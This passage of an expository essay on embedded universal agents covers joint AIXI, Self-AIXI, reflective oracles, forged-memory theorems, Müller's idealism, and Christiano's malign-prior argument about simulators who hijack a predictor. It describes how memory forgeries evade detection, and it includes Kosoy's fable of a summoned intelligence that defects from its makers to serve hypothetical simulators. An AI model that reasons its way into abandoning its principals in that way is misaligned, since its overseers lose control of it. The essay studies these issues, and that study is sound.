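Because the weight is a product, learning about the policy gives no information about the environment. The percept predictions then agree with ordinary AIXI's up to a constant factor. In this setting, dualism is the assumption that the agent and its world are independent.

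Joint AIXI has a weakness that AIXI doesn't. Its choices are harder to compute than its hypotheses, so its hypotheses don't include the process that produces its history. The usual guarantee of convergence therefore doesn't apply, and Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They use a very simple environment in which each percept copies the last action, a pattern a person would see after a few steps. For some infinite sequence of actions, the joint mixture never fully learns this pattern. The probability it gives to the correct percept falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often. The probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts therefore shrinks to zero, whereas AIXI's own mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive level. No program can generate these actions, just as none can generate the readings of the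 rigged sensor described earlier.

When the predictions are normalised, however, the mixture learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps sending percepts. Wyeth and Hutter prove that its probability for the correct next percept tends to 1, whatever actions the adversary chooses. The proof works because such an environment must be computable, so a program can calculate each percept from the history before it. Convergence may be slow, because Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that a normalised predictor's errors on selected bits can have an infinite sum when an adversary picks the rest of the string.

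Together, the two theorems show that the probability missing before normalisation must belong to programs that print nothing more, since the wrong copy's share shrinks to nothing after normalisation. If we read missing probability as the chance that the history ends, the chance joint AIXI assigns to sudden death does not shrink to nothing, however much experience it has. Normalising removes that chance, but only by making an end to the history impossible to represent. A designer who normalises would have to represent the robot's death as an endless run of blank percepts.

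The positive theorem covers deterministic environments, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to random ones, although they haven't ruled it out. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that lead to the failure. If it wouldn't, the failure might never occur in practice. Wyeth and Hutter would also like a guarantee of fast learning on the histories that the agent actually produces, like the one AIXI has.

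They mention another mixture that may avoid some of these problems. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment by keeping only the hypothesis's predictions of percepts, then mixes the environments. Only percepts change the weights, and the mixture gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that either of the other two would give it. It therefore can't fail on the copying environment the way joint AIXI does.

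One of joint AIXI's hypotheses can represent damage to its computer with the rule "after the anvil falls, the robot always presses left". But joint AIXI still plans by choosing the best action at every later step, without using its predictions of its own behaviour. Suppose the lamp lights up on the right. When joint AIXI considers pressing the right button, it treats that press as evidence against the hypothesis that it always presses left, and it expects the full 10 points. It therefore values pulling the lever at 11 points, the same as AIXI does, even if it predicts that it will press left.

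### Putting the agent among its own hypotheses

Joint AIXI's trouble began because the agent was missing from its own hypotheses. Adding AIXI to the list doesn't fix this, because the new list gives a new mixture, and the best policy for that mixture may again be missing from the list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the same repeating problem for two players who try to include each other's policies among their hypotheses. Solving it requires a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents who reason with it.

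Reflective oracles make this possible. An oracle is a device that answers questions an ordinary program may be unable to answer. A reflective oracle answers questions like "is the probability that program $T$ outputs 1 greater than $q$?", where $T$ may itself query the same oracle. This seems to lead to a contradiction. Suppose $T$ queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than a half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answers yes, $T$ never outputs 1, and if it always answers no, $T$ always outputs 1.

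The oracle avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly $q$. If it answers yes half the time, $T$ outputs 1 half the time, and the oracle has made no mistake. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that an oracle can be consistent in this way for all programs at once. Jan Leike and colleagues later showed that for some such oracles, a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though it may never be clear that they have settled.

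An agent can use the oracle to decide which of two actions has the higher expected reward. If its hypotheses are programs with access to the same oracle, its own policy is no harder to compute than they are. Its hypotheses can then include a room that contains another agent of the same kind, or a computer running the agent's own policy. This answers Rob B's complaint that two physically identical AIXI agents could never fully understand each other. Wyeth and Hutter rate the approach highly, mainly because a program can approximate some of these oracles, and therefore the agent. They also no longer see a reason to treat the agent's own actions as if an adversary chose them. But the approach still assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear what it implies about an agent that improves itself.

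Such an agent can represent a copy of itself under an anvil, including the copy's broken computer and what that computer does next. It can likewise represent changes to the code of a machine just like it, but not yet changes to its own code, because it still plans as AIXI does and assumes it will make its own later choices well. It will pull the lever unless experience has taught it to expect garbled actions.

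### Using the self-prediction to plan

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that uses predictions of its own behavior to choose actions. It has a mixture over environments, like AIXI's, and a second mixture, $\zeta$, over policies, which predicts what the agent itself will do. For each action available now, Self-AIXI calculates the expected reward of taking that action and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected reward.

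This can make the difference with the lever. Suppose $\zeta$ gives probability 0.9 to "always press left after the anvil" and 0.1 to "press the lit button". Pulling the lever is then worth

$$1+0.9\times5+0.1\times10=6.5$$

points, and leaving it alone is still worth 10. So Self-AIXI leaves the lever alone, and it doesn't need to pretend that the buttons are broken. The magnet tests could teach it this, provided that its record contains the presses that really happened. That is the record from which AIXI would have learned nothing.

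Self-AIXI's choices converge to those of AIXI under certain assumptions, one of which is that $\zeta$ includes the policy Self-AIXI follows. Catt and colleagues did not prove that a suitable $\zeta$ exists, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that reflective oracles can supply one. The convergence result applies to a robot that always carries out the action it selects. The self-model can provide extra information when that condition fails, as it does when a magnet interferes with the robot's actions.

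However, Self-AIXI keeps its two mixtures separate, with the independent weights that Wyeth and Hutter identified with dualism. If it watches an anvil crush another robot of the same make, it learns something about robots in its environment, but the weights in $\zeta$ don't change, because only its own actions update them. It can predict that it will behave differently after an accident, but it can't infer this from the physics of its processor.

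*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes the separation. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which includes how the agent learns and gives joint probabilities for the agent's actions and percepts. The agent updates a single mixture of universes on both, so its percepts can change its beliefs about itself and its actions can change its beliefs about the world.

A preference for short descriptions makes this connection useful. Suppose a universe contains ten robots, each with a 500-bit control program. Describing ten unrelated programs takes 5,000 bits, but if the robots all run the same program, 500 bits and a short instruction to copy it are enough. The universal prior therefore strongly favours universes in which similar robots work alike. The paper proves a related general result, that under such a prior the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information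 about each other. An agent that sees a magnet disable one robot can come to expect that the magnet would disable it too. This is close to what Rob B meant by thinking of oneself as one mind among many.

The paper applies the idea mainly to cooperation. Two copies of an agent must each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each would do better by defecting if the other's choice were fixed. An agent of this kind reasons that its copy will probably choose as it does, so it cooperates. To ensure that the mixture contains the universe in which this happens, the paper extends reflective oracles to its own setting and also constructs an alternative, a universal predictor that the programs in its own mixture can consult.

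Its ideal agent would still pull the lever. The agent starts with a model that predicts both its actions and its percepts, but when planning, it replaces the predictions of its own actions with the best possible policy. The expected value is then 11 points, by the same reasoning as for joint AIXI. The paper also describes agents that plan only a limited number of steps ahead. One that planned a single step and relied on its self-model for the rest, as Self-AIXI does, would calculate about 6 points and not pull the lever. A less thorough planner would therefore be safer here.

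These universes represent changes to the agent's code only as changes in its behaviour. Suppose a saboteur could make the robot turn left by damaging its processor or by crossing two wires in its arm. If the actions and percepts have the same probabilities either way, the theory treats both cases as a single universe. That is often enough for planning, since the rewards are the same too, but an engineer couldn't use the theory to find out which part to repair.

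Memory is a harder case because Joint AIXI, Self-AIXI and the embedded agent all calculate their next prediction from the full history of actions and percepts, which they assume is correct. Each can learn that a robot with damaged memory acts strangely, but none, as defined, allows for the possibility that the history it is now using has been forged. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further toward allowing for this, and in their most extreme model the agent is only a collection of bits in the environment's memory.

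## What if the record of past observations has been altered?

Suppose a saboteur leaves the robot's camera alone but replaces last year's footage in its memory with different footage. Solomonoff induction takes the stored string as given, so the inductor's only evidence about last year is now what the saboteur wrote. If someone instead plays a recording to the camera, the string still records what the camera received, and the inductor can weigh hypotheses about where those bits came from.

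Changing one stored bit can greatly change the inductor's predictions. In the lamp example, ten alternating bits gave the hypothesis of strict alternation a weight of 97%. If the saboteur changes the second stored bit from dark to lit, the record starts with three lit frames in a row, which strict alternation rules out. That hypothesis's weight drops to zero, and the probability that the next bit alternates drops from 0.985 to 0.5. Checking old predictions doesn't help, because the inductor would recalculate them from the false string.

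A clumsy forgery may still leave a pattern. If the footage jumps where the false year ends, a program that prints one kind of footage and then another may predict both the string and tomorrow's frames well. But on this hypothesis, the false year still came in as percepts. The reference machine cannot change a bit it has already printed, so none of its programs can print one past and later replace it with another.

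### An environment that writes the memory

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, drop the assumption that the record is safe. They keep the agent's program out of reach, as in the dualistic model, but make its memory part of the environment. At each step the agent acts, and the environment outputs a complete history of actions and observations, which may have any length. That history becomes the agent's next memory:

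$$m_{t+1}=o_t$$

The agent then plans as if this history were correct. A memory is either true or counterfeit. It is true if it has one action and one observation for every step so far, and if each earlier memory appears unaltered at the start of the next.

The three agents studied differ in what they maximise. A reward-seeking agent, such as AIXI, maximises the rewards in its observations. A prediction-seeking agent earns 1 point when the observation it thought most likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. A knowledge-seeking agent's utility is $-\rho(o_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})$, where $\rho$ is the total initial weight of the environments that fit its history, so it gains by ruling environments out.

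Suppose two environments remain, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and they differ only in what is behind a door. A prediction-seeking robot planning one step ahead stares at the wall, because it is certain to predict correctly there but would be right only 60% of the time at the door. A knowledge-seeking robot opens the door, because doing so has an expected utility of $-(0.6^2+0.4^2)=-0.52$, compared with $-1$ for staring at the wall. A reward-seeking robot opens the door only if it expects more reward that way.

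### Which forgeries can an agent detect?

An agent's record includes its own actions, which gives it a check that a pure predictor lacks. If the agent chooses actions by a fixed rule, it can work out what it would have done after each recorded observation. Orseau and Ring prove that if the record contains a different action, the record is counterfeit. The check can also expose a forged observation if the agent would have responded to it with an action other than the one recorded.

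This proof assumes that the agent's program has not changed and that its body carried out the actions it chose. If a magnet can garble the robot's button presses, the record may be accurate even when it shows a press the robot would not have chosen. The check is also weaker for an agent that acts at random, since it might have taken almost any recorded action.

Their second theorem shows that the check guarantees little. They describe an environment that lets the history grow normally for $N$ steps, cuts off the last half of the new entries, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats the cycle. When the observation is changed, no recorded action follows it, so every action on record is still one the agent would have chosen. With $N=10$, a thousand steps include a hundred undetected alterations and leave a memory of about 500 entries. An interrogator with this power could ask a question,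 erase it, and try another, learning more about the agent than the agent could know it had revealed.

A reliable clock would expose this trick, since the record is too short for the time that has passed. Orseau and Ring therefore also consider forgeries of the right length. For these they give informal arguments, which they call "statements", because full proofs would need more formalism.

They argue that the prediction-seeking agent can be fooled infinitely often, even with a clock. Suppose one environment always adds a 0 to the record and another always adds a 1. After finitely many errors, the agent predicts either sequence perfectly, and from then on, they argue, a program can compute its actions. A third environment can then construct the full history the agent would have had in each of the other two, and switch between these histories at every step. The observations in the agent's memory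 then alternate between all 0s and all 1s. Both histories have the right length and contain only actions the agent would have taken.

The argument for the reward-seeking agent is similar. In some environments it stops exploring and settles into behaviour that a program can compute. Extra exploration may not protect it, because it must still spend a growing share of its time collecting rewards, and a forger may be able to predict when it will do so. It also cannot rely on encrypting its history, since many environments give it no way to write to its own memory.

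The knowledge-seeking agent does better. Orseau and Ring argue that no environment can alter the agent's record infinitely often without leaving a detectable error, because no environment can keep predicting the agent's actions. If one could, there would be a second environment that responds like the true one to every action the agent takes and differently only to actions it never takes. The agent would never tell the two apart, which contradicts Orseau's earlier theorem that this agent eventually learns its environment.

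They note that a forger might not need to predict the agent's actions if he could transform the existing record into another consistent one. Swapping all the 0s and 1s fails, because the agent's first action is always the same, but they haven't ruled out every other transformation. Even if the argument holds, "finitely many" alterations could include one that replaces the whole past. The protection also depends on the agent being incomputable, because a forger, like the saboteur with the rigged sensor, could predict a computable approximation by running a copy of it.

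### When acting at random is better

A third theorem concerns agents that can't tell one step from another. Suppose the environment leaves the agent with the same memory after each of its first two actions and gives no reward. From the third step on, the agent gets 1 point whenever its action differs from its second action. Otherwise it gets nothing, and the environment restores that same memory. A deterministic agent always does the same thing when it has the same memory, so it repeats its second action forever and gets no points, while an agent that picks its actions at random sometimes gets the point.

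Orseau and Ring give the random agent's average reward as $1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. But the environment they describe yields $1-1/|A|$, because every action but one earns the point. The two figures agree when there are two actions, but with five they are 0.2 and 0.8. An environment that rewarded only one particular alternative, such as the next action on a list, would yield $1/|A|$. The theorem holds either way, since the deterministic agent's average reward is zero.

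AIXI never needs to randomise in its usual setting, because its complete history distinguishes every step from every other. If the environment can erase that history, AIXI may be unable to tell some steps apart. Randomising then lets it take different actions at those steps, which a deterministic policy cannot do.

### A probability for the present memory

All these agents trust their memories. To design one that doesn't, Orseau and Ring treat the present memory $m$ as the only evidence. The agent doesn't know what its earlier memories were, or even how many steps have passed. For a passive observer and deterministic environments, they define

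$$\overset{*}{\rho}(m)=\sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,U(q)_t=m}\gamma_t$$

Here $w_q$ is the initial weight of environment $q$, and the inner sum covers every step $t$ at which $q$ would produce the memory $m$. The discount $\gamma_t$ gives later steps less weight, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of all the discounts. In effect, $\gamma_t/\Gamma$ is the probability that the present step is number $t$. Some discount is necessary because equal positive weights for infinitely many steps would sum to infinity. An environment's probability given the memory is its share of the total.

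Suppose the robot's memory contains only $L$ quiet readings. An honest environment, with weight 0.99, adds one quiet reading at each step, so this memory occurs only at step $L$. A forged environment, with weight 0.01, overwrites the memory with the same $L$ readings at every step. If the discount halves with each step, so that $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$ and $\Gamma=1$, the honest environment contributes $0.99\times2^{-L}$ and the forged one the full 0.01.

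| Quiet readings in memory | Honest contribution | Forged contribution | Probability of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.124 | 0.01 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 0.00097 | 0.01 | 91% |
| 20 | 0.0000009 | 0.01 | 99.99% |

So the robot becomes more suspicious as its memory gets longer, even if every entry is true. The discount makes late steps so improbable that the robot takes a long honest record for a forgery. Giving the forged environment its proper universal weight would make it less likely as $L$ grows, because its program has to specify the readings. But specifying them takes only about $K(L)$ bits, while the halving discount penalizes the honest environment by $L$ bits.

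Orseau and Ring suggest the milder discount $\gamma_t=2^{-K(t)}$, under which the honest and the forged environments contribute about equally. A third environment, which lists every possible memory in turn, contributes about as much. It reaches the robot's memory at some step $T$, and since $T$ and the memory can each be computed from the other, their description lengths differ by at most a constant. All three contributions are therefore within a constant factor of $2^{-K(L)}$. That factor depends on the reference machine, so under this discount the robot has no machine-independent reason to trust a long quiet record.

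Actions cause a further problem. To choose an action, the agent must predict what it will do with its next memory. It won't know then which memory came before, so it has to consider what it would have done in every possible earlier state, and so on without end. Orseau and Ring stop this regress by counting every possible sequence of past actions equally. As a result, a record of actions the agent would never have taken gets no penalty, even though, by their first theorem, such a record proves forgery. They concede that there may be no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities.

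### An agent made of the environment's bits

The companion paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), makes the agent's program as vulnerable as its memory. It first lets the environment change both. The agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program it actually gets, and a separate computer of unlimited power still runs that program. The paper then removes this computer, so that the environment carries out the agent's calculations as well.

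The agent is now a string of bits on one of the environment's tapes. The designers choose only its initial program $\pi_1$, which may have at most a fixed number of bits, and the best program is the one with the highest value of

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is whatever the agent's bits have become at step $t$, $\rho$ gives the probabilities of these changes, and $u$ scores the result. The formula no longer has separate terms for actions and observations.

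For example, the environment could be the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart", and it scores 1 point for every step that the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial program keeps the heart intact for longest on average, and it may have to learn about gliders to do so.

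The definition treats a forged memory like any other change to the agent's bits. If checking old records helps the heart to survive, the best program will check them. But the definition ranks programs by their results and gives no method for checking a record or deciding how far to trust it. Orseau and Ring also admit that we know very little about $\rho$, which stands for the universe we live in.

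Wyeth and Hutter think the model appears to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. Their doubt seems justified for forged records. The model can describe any forgery, but it can't favour a true record over a false one without assumptions about which changes are likely.

### Müller and the Boltzmann brain

The physicist Markus Müller also starts from the present memory, but he does not try to work out how it came about. In *Law without law* (2018), he describes an observer by a string of bits that includes everything it currently observes and remembers. His single postulate is that Solomonoff induction correctly predicts what the observer will see next. In his simplest model, a state $x$ is followed by $x0$ or $x1$, with probabilities given by the normalised form of $M(b\mid x)$. He treats these probabilities as a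 law of nature, not as anyone's opinion.

Müller now calls this approach algorithmic idealism and applies it to an extreme case of false memory, the Boltzmann brain. This is a chance arrangement of matter that works like a human brain and has memories of a life that never happened. In a large enough universe, random fluctuations would produce such brains, and a cosmological model might predict far more of them than of ordinary ones. An observer who counts brains may then conclude that he is probably a Boltzmann brain. If so, he should expect to disintegrate, or to see something like intense radiation instead of the night sky.

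*Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), Müller's fullest statement of the view for non-specialists, replies that physics gives only the number of brains. Turning that number into a probability also requires the principle that one is equally likely to be any of the copies. Müller rejects both this principle and the question "am I a Boltzmann brain?" On his view, an observer is the state $x$, which both brains contain, and is not located in either of them. He concludes that one should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are.

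*Realism about the external world* holds that it still makes sense to wonder about the future, such as whether the next hundred bits, $y$, will look like ordinary life or like the experience of a Boltzmann brain. The number of Boltzmann brains doesn't appear in $P(y\mid x)$, which depends on how easily a program can get from the past observations, $x$, to $y$. This favours a continuation of the regularities in $x$.

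Any particular burst of noise is improbable, but there are about $2^{100}$ noisy strings of a hundred bits, so together they would be likely if the order in $x$ were about to break down. They are unlikely because it takes extra bits to specify that the order breaks down now. As with the long run of ones described earlier, the probability of a break after a long, orderly past is small but not zero, so "never bet" means only that the odds are poor.

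One can reject the idea that we are Boltzmann brains without giving up belief in an external world. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that a theory implying we are probably Boltzmann brains undermines itself, because the records that support it would then be products of chance. This argument doesn't rule out ordinary sabotage of the robot's records. Someone who rewrites a year of footage may leave plenty of sound evidence elsewhere, including evidence of what he did, so the hypothesis of tampering need not undermine itself.

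A sceptic can object that Müller assumes what is in dispute. The worry about Boltzmann brains is that an orderly memory might be no guide to what comes next, and Müller postulates that induction from the present state always works. He defends the postulate by its other consequences. He proves for the simplest model that an observer governed by $M$ has a probability of at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ of ending up with experiences that follow any given computable law $\mu$. This lower bound is highest for simple laws, which fits the orderly world we see. That fit gives the postulate some support, but other theories also fit an orderly world, and nobody else can check what an observer experiences in the exotic cases.

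Müller's model also doesn't allow an observer's past record to be altered. States in it can only grow, so the beginning of $x$ is always a true record of the observer's earlier states, and even a Boltzmann brain's memories would count as its real past. He calls this feature unrealistic and unmotivated. He is working on a version in which states can lose information, but he has not yet shown that his theorems still hold in it.

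Even a successful version might not help the robot's makers. Müller imagines someone who runs a simulated world and puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to the house of an inhabitant, Charlie. The figure of Charlie on the screen reacts with surprise. But Charlie's state before she sees the rabbit is unchanged, so on Müller's theory her own future most probably continues without it. He calls the figure a "probabilistic changeling" because it no longer shows what most probably happens to the original Charlie.

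The same reasoning applies to a robot whose memory somebody has filled with a year of images of a quiet corridor before putting it in a busy workshop. If the false record is rich and regular enough, the theory predicts that an observer in that state will keep seeing the corridor. But the actual robot will see the workshop, and its makers need to know what that robot will do.

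## Could beings who simulate the observer control its predictions?

The tampering hypotheses discussed so far, such as the replay that starts at reading $T$, take more bits to describe than a camera that works normally, so they started out less likely. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a kind of tampering that might take fewer bits. In his scenario, intelligent beings in another universe simulate the robot's world, supply correct readings for as long as it suits them, and then supply false ones. If the programs that contain such beings are shorter than any description of the camera's feed without tampering, those programs hold most of the weight, and the beings control what the robot predicts. Christiano therefore argued that the universal prior is "malign".

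### The argument in steps

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, expands Christiano's argument and introduces it with an invented programming language. The language works like Python, except that it ignores any character outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Typing a whole program this way would make it ten times as long, so it is shorter to type only Python's command for running quoted text this way and put an ordinary Python program inside the quotation marks. Almost every short program in the new language therefore runs mostly as ordinary Python, bypassing any safety features of the new language. The shortest program for a camera's feed might likewise simulate another universe in which the feed is computed.

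The argument then goes as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes, such as the Game of Life. The universal prior doesn't penalise a program for running a very long time.
2. In some of these universes, beings with goals evolve, learn to reason, and gain control of much of their surroundings.
3. They discover that their physics is simple. They infer that some short program simulates their universe and prints whatever happens at an easily described place, such as one cell read at regular intervals. By controlling that place, they control one of the hypotheses in the universal prior.
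4. They work out which civilisations elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, and what data those civilisations feed into it.
5. They write the same data at the easily described place. The program that contains them therefore predicts correctly and keeps its weight while its rivals fail.
6. When a decision they care about comes up, they write a false continuation, chosen to make the people who rely on the prediction act as they want.

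In Christiano's argument, a program can predict correctly for a while and then depart without needing an extra instruction to do so. The departure follows from the laws of the simulated universe, just as burglaries on Earth follow from the laws of physics without being written into them. Xu therefore holds that the beings' plan adds nothing to the length of the program. The replay at $T$ was different because somebody had to add the instruction to depart, which made the program longer than one that never departs.

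### What each hypothesis pays

A program that explains the camera's feed by ordinary physics must specify the laws and starting state of the universe, as well as a bridge hypothesis that finds the right chip and turns its voltages into bits.

Describing only the robot's surroundings does not make the program shorter. One sceptic, who set out to refute Christiano's argument by arithmetic, compared the number of bits involved for a human observer. Someone who lives for 80 years and receives ten million bits a second takes in about $10^{16}$ bits. Listing the states of the Earth's roughly $10^{51}$ electrons would take something like $10^{51}$ bits, vastly more than the data the list is supposed to compress. A program that runs the whole universe from its simple beginning is much shorter, but it then has to locate the observer within that universe.

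The observable universe contains about $10^{185}$ Planck volumes (a tiny natural unit of volume) and is about $10^{61}$ Planck times old. Specifying one location therefore takes about 615 bits, and specifying one moment takes about 203. The rule for reading a chip's output may take a few thousand more. If quantum physics makes the universe branch, the program must also specify the branch. The sceptic guessed that a human observer would take about 100 million bits in all.

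The simulators' program has a different bill. Let $P$ be the robot's universe and $S$ the simulators'. Let $c$ be the number of bits that it takes to find the camera in $P$ and read it, and $o$ the number that it takes to specify where in $S$ the simulators write. Finally, suppose that $n$ data streams in $P$ guide important decisions through the universal prior. The lengths are then roughly

$$\ell_{\text{physics}}=K(P)+c$$

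$$\ell_{\text{simulators}}=K(S)+o+K(P)+\log_2 n$$

The simulators' program has to single out the robot's data from everything else they might write, which means choosing the universe $P$ and then one of the $n$ streams. It doesn't pay $c$, because the simulators only bother with streams on which somebody bases an important decision. Their program is the shorter one if

$$K(S)+o+\log_2 n<c$$

Xu estimates $K(S)+o$ at about 16 bytes (128 bits): six bytes for the Game of Life in a favourable language, eight for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and two for the rule that reads a cell. If $c$ is 4,000 bits and the robot's makers are the only people in their universe to use the method, the simulators' program is 3,872 bits shorter. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, points out in the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that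 even a saving of 100 bits gives the simulators odds of $2^{100}$ to 1.

The result depends heavily on the guesses. At the top of Xu's range for $K(S)+o$, which is 1,000 bytes or 8,000 bits, the simulators' program is 4,000 bits longer than the honest one. The simulators also have no advantage if the universe contains as many users of the prior as cameras like the robot's, because $\log_2 n$ is then about as large as $c$. The sceptic who did the arithmetic concluded that such a universe would probably be safe, and that the danger is greatest for the first person to use the method for a momentous decision.

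Xu also estimates more generally that by the time anyone uses the prior for an important decision, the data include at least a million bytes of information about who is deciding what, and with which reference machine. Specifying a universe with reasoning beings takes only 10 to 1,000 of those bytes, which leaves nearly all of them to specify properties that would make the beings care about this decision. This estimate is the weakest part of the accounting, because a million bytes of data may have a much shorter description. Xu also acknowledges that the reasoning is partly in the wrong order.

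#### Aiming at the decisions that matter

No predictor can do better than the universal prior on every possible string, but the simulators don't need to predict every string. They can ignore universes without life, decisions without consequences, and predictors whose reference machine gives the simulators a long description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that suits a given group of simulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases saves the simulators another 30 to 40 bits. Christiano calls this saving the anthropic update, because it comes from conditioning on what kind of observer is receiving the data.

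Critics reply that a program could be shortened in the same way without containing any simulators. Its instruction could simply be "print a data stream that somebody feeds into a predictor of this kind", and nothing in the program would have a motive to lie later. Defenders answer that this instruction is long, since it has to describe the universal prior and what makes a decision important. A universe in which reasoners evolve may take only a few dozen bytes to describe, and the reasoners then work out the rest themselves. Nobody has counted the bits on either side, and much of the argument depends on which program is shorter.

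### Which observer am I?

The term $c$ is the number of bits needed to answer the question "which observer am I?". In the late 1990s, on a mailing list he ran, Wei Dai proposed a general theory of self-location based on counting bits in this way, though he has since rejected it. The theory, called UDASSA for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption", gives each observer's experience at a moment a probability that halves with every extra bit needed to single that experience out.

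Running more copies of an observer therefore doesn't make it proportionally more likely that the observer is a copy. If the simulators run a trillion copies of the robot's world, singling out one takes about 40 bits. Each copy then has about a trillionth of the weight a lone copy would have, and together they weigh about as much as one, so the simulators' advantage has to come from short descriptions.

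In a review of Xu's essay, Kosoy explains the advantage with a fable. Seven wizards summon a being of great intelligence to save their world from monsters. She soon understands the laws of that world, but they don't explain why she is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. So she studies which simple universes produce intelligent life, and what that life tends to want. She finds that many civilisations would have a motive to simulate a powerful newcomer at exactly this point. The simulation hypothesis explains very well why she is herself, even though it explains nothing about the monsters, so she stops working for the wizards and starts working for the simulators.

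The milkmaid, thinking about the same world, would have much less reason to believe in simulators, since nobody gains much by deceiving her. Strangely, the argument implies that two people who agree about every fact of physics could hold opposite views about whether their world is a simulation, because one of them has an important job.

Cole Wyeth used to think that this was not a defect. He reasoned that if the universal prior gives simulators significant weight, then we should too, and shouldn't call it an attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) partly withdraws this view. Anyone who makes predictions about our universe is part of it, so a predictor should not be surprised that its data come from a sensor attached to something that thinks. Solomonoff induction doesn't start from this assumption, and under its prior the data could come from the inside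 of a star or a random cloud of dust. The robot's position is therefore a surprising fact that needs an explanation, and the simulators provide one.

Wyeth compares this to an argument for intelligent design, which he summarizes as "I think, therefore God exists." The argument is that you were unlikely to be a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe with you in mind, and you should find out what that being wants. Wyeth considers this a bad argument, but one that Solomonoff induction may give more weight than people should.

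### Could the simulators do it?

The simulators can't see which part of their universe the program prints. A program may print one cell, every cell, or some complicated function of them, and nothing inside the universe depends on that choice. One critic gave the example of a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which can write a 0, write a 1, or do nothing. Even simulators who have worked out everything else about their machine face $3^{80}$ possibilities, and identifying the correct one takes about 127 bits. The critic added that a rational civilisation wouldn't use its resources on such a guess.

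Defenders accept that almost all guesses will be wrong, but they point out that the honest hypothesis has the same problem, since hardly any reading rule applied to our universe prints the output of the robot's camera. The engineers who built the camera did nothing to make such a rule short, whereas the simulators can pick the places with the shortest descriptions and write at many of them at once. The simulators can also save resources by making the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which adds about 7 bits to the description of their hypothesis. The comparison seems to favour the simulators if they try at all. Whether they would try depends on the motives of unknown beings, which can't be inferred from description lengths.

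Different groups of simulators may also want different things, so their false predictions might cancel out. Xu replies that one group with the shortest description may hold most of the weight. Even a hundred groups of equal weight could take turns interfering, so that each gets the false prediction it wants with a probability of 1%.

#### The limits of computation

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, raises a more basic difficulty. The universal prior is incomputable and the simulators live inside a program, so they can't calculate the prior or simulate anybody who really uses it. At best they can study people who use a computable approximation, and then somebody has to show that what works against the approximation also works against the universal prior itself.

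Simulators would face a different problem in attacking an approximation of Solomonoff induction. An approximation good enough to be worth attacking runs many programs, including the one that contains the simulators, so they would be simulating a world that simulates them. Each simulation runs slower than the world running it. By the time theirs reaches the moment when somebody reads their output, that moment is already in their past, and they can no longer change what they wrote.

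There are fairly good replies to this objection. The simulators don't have to simulate the predictor, because they only need the data that people feed into it. They can simulate the robot's world and stop at the first use of the device. To go further, they can follow every possible answer the device might give, which adds one bit of complexity to their hypothesis for each bit of the answer. The honest hypothesis needs the same extra bits, since any program has to treat the answers of an incomputable device largely as noise.

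The simulators may not need to run anything either. One reader of nostalgebraist's post compared them to an expert, one of ten advising a government, who can guess how the officials will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. Another reader imagined people who leave a plaque at the centre of their universe for anyone who looks there at some very late and easily described time, which avoids the problem of being too slow. nostalgebraist had already granted that guessing the place is easy. The plaque doesn't help with the harder problem of knowing which output would serve one's purposes in a world that one can't simulate.

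The ideal method differs from anything that somebody could build, because a practical approximation has to stop slow programs. A program that runs a universe whose inhabitants evolve and then simulate other universes would be extremely slow. The sceptic who discussed electrons accepted that a true Solomonoff inductor would be untrustworthy for important decisions, but called this a curiosity and not a big deal, because nobody has one.

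Kosoy disagrees, arguing in her review that the attack needs only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated in terms of the predictor's own percepts, and enough intelligence to reason about what simulators elsewhere would want. The predictor can reason about simulators without running them. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, likewise holds that the argument for the attack depends little on Solomonoff induction. If they are right, the limits on computation protect a weak predictor better than a strong one. But inferring what simulators might want leaves more room for doubt than running them, and a predictor that knows how shaky its inference is has no obvious reason to reach odds of $2^{100}$.

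### What ordinary readings do to the simulators' weight

Suppose the robot's feed runs for years and nothing odd happens. Any simulation whose simulators planned to interfere during those years has lost its weight. Dai, in a reply that Wyeth quotes, argues that this needn't reduce the combined weight of all the simulations. When an interference doesn't match the real world, the simulators can abandon that simulation and use the computer for another, which follows the real history up to the present and diverges later. There would always be new simulations that fit everything seen so far.

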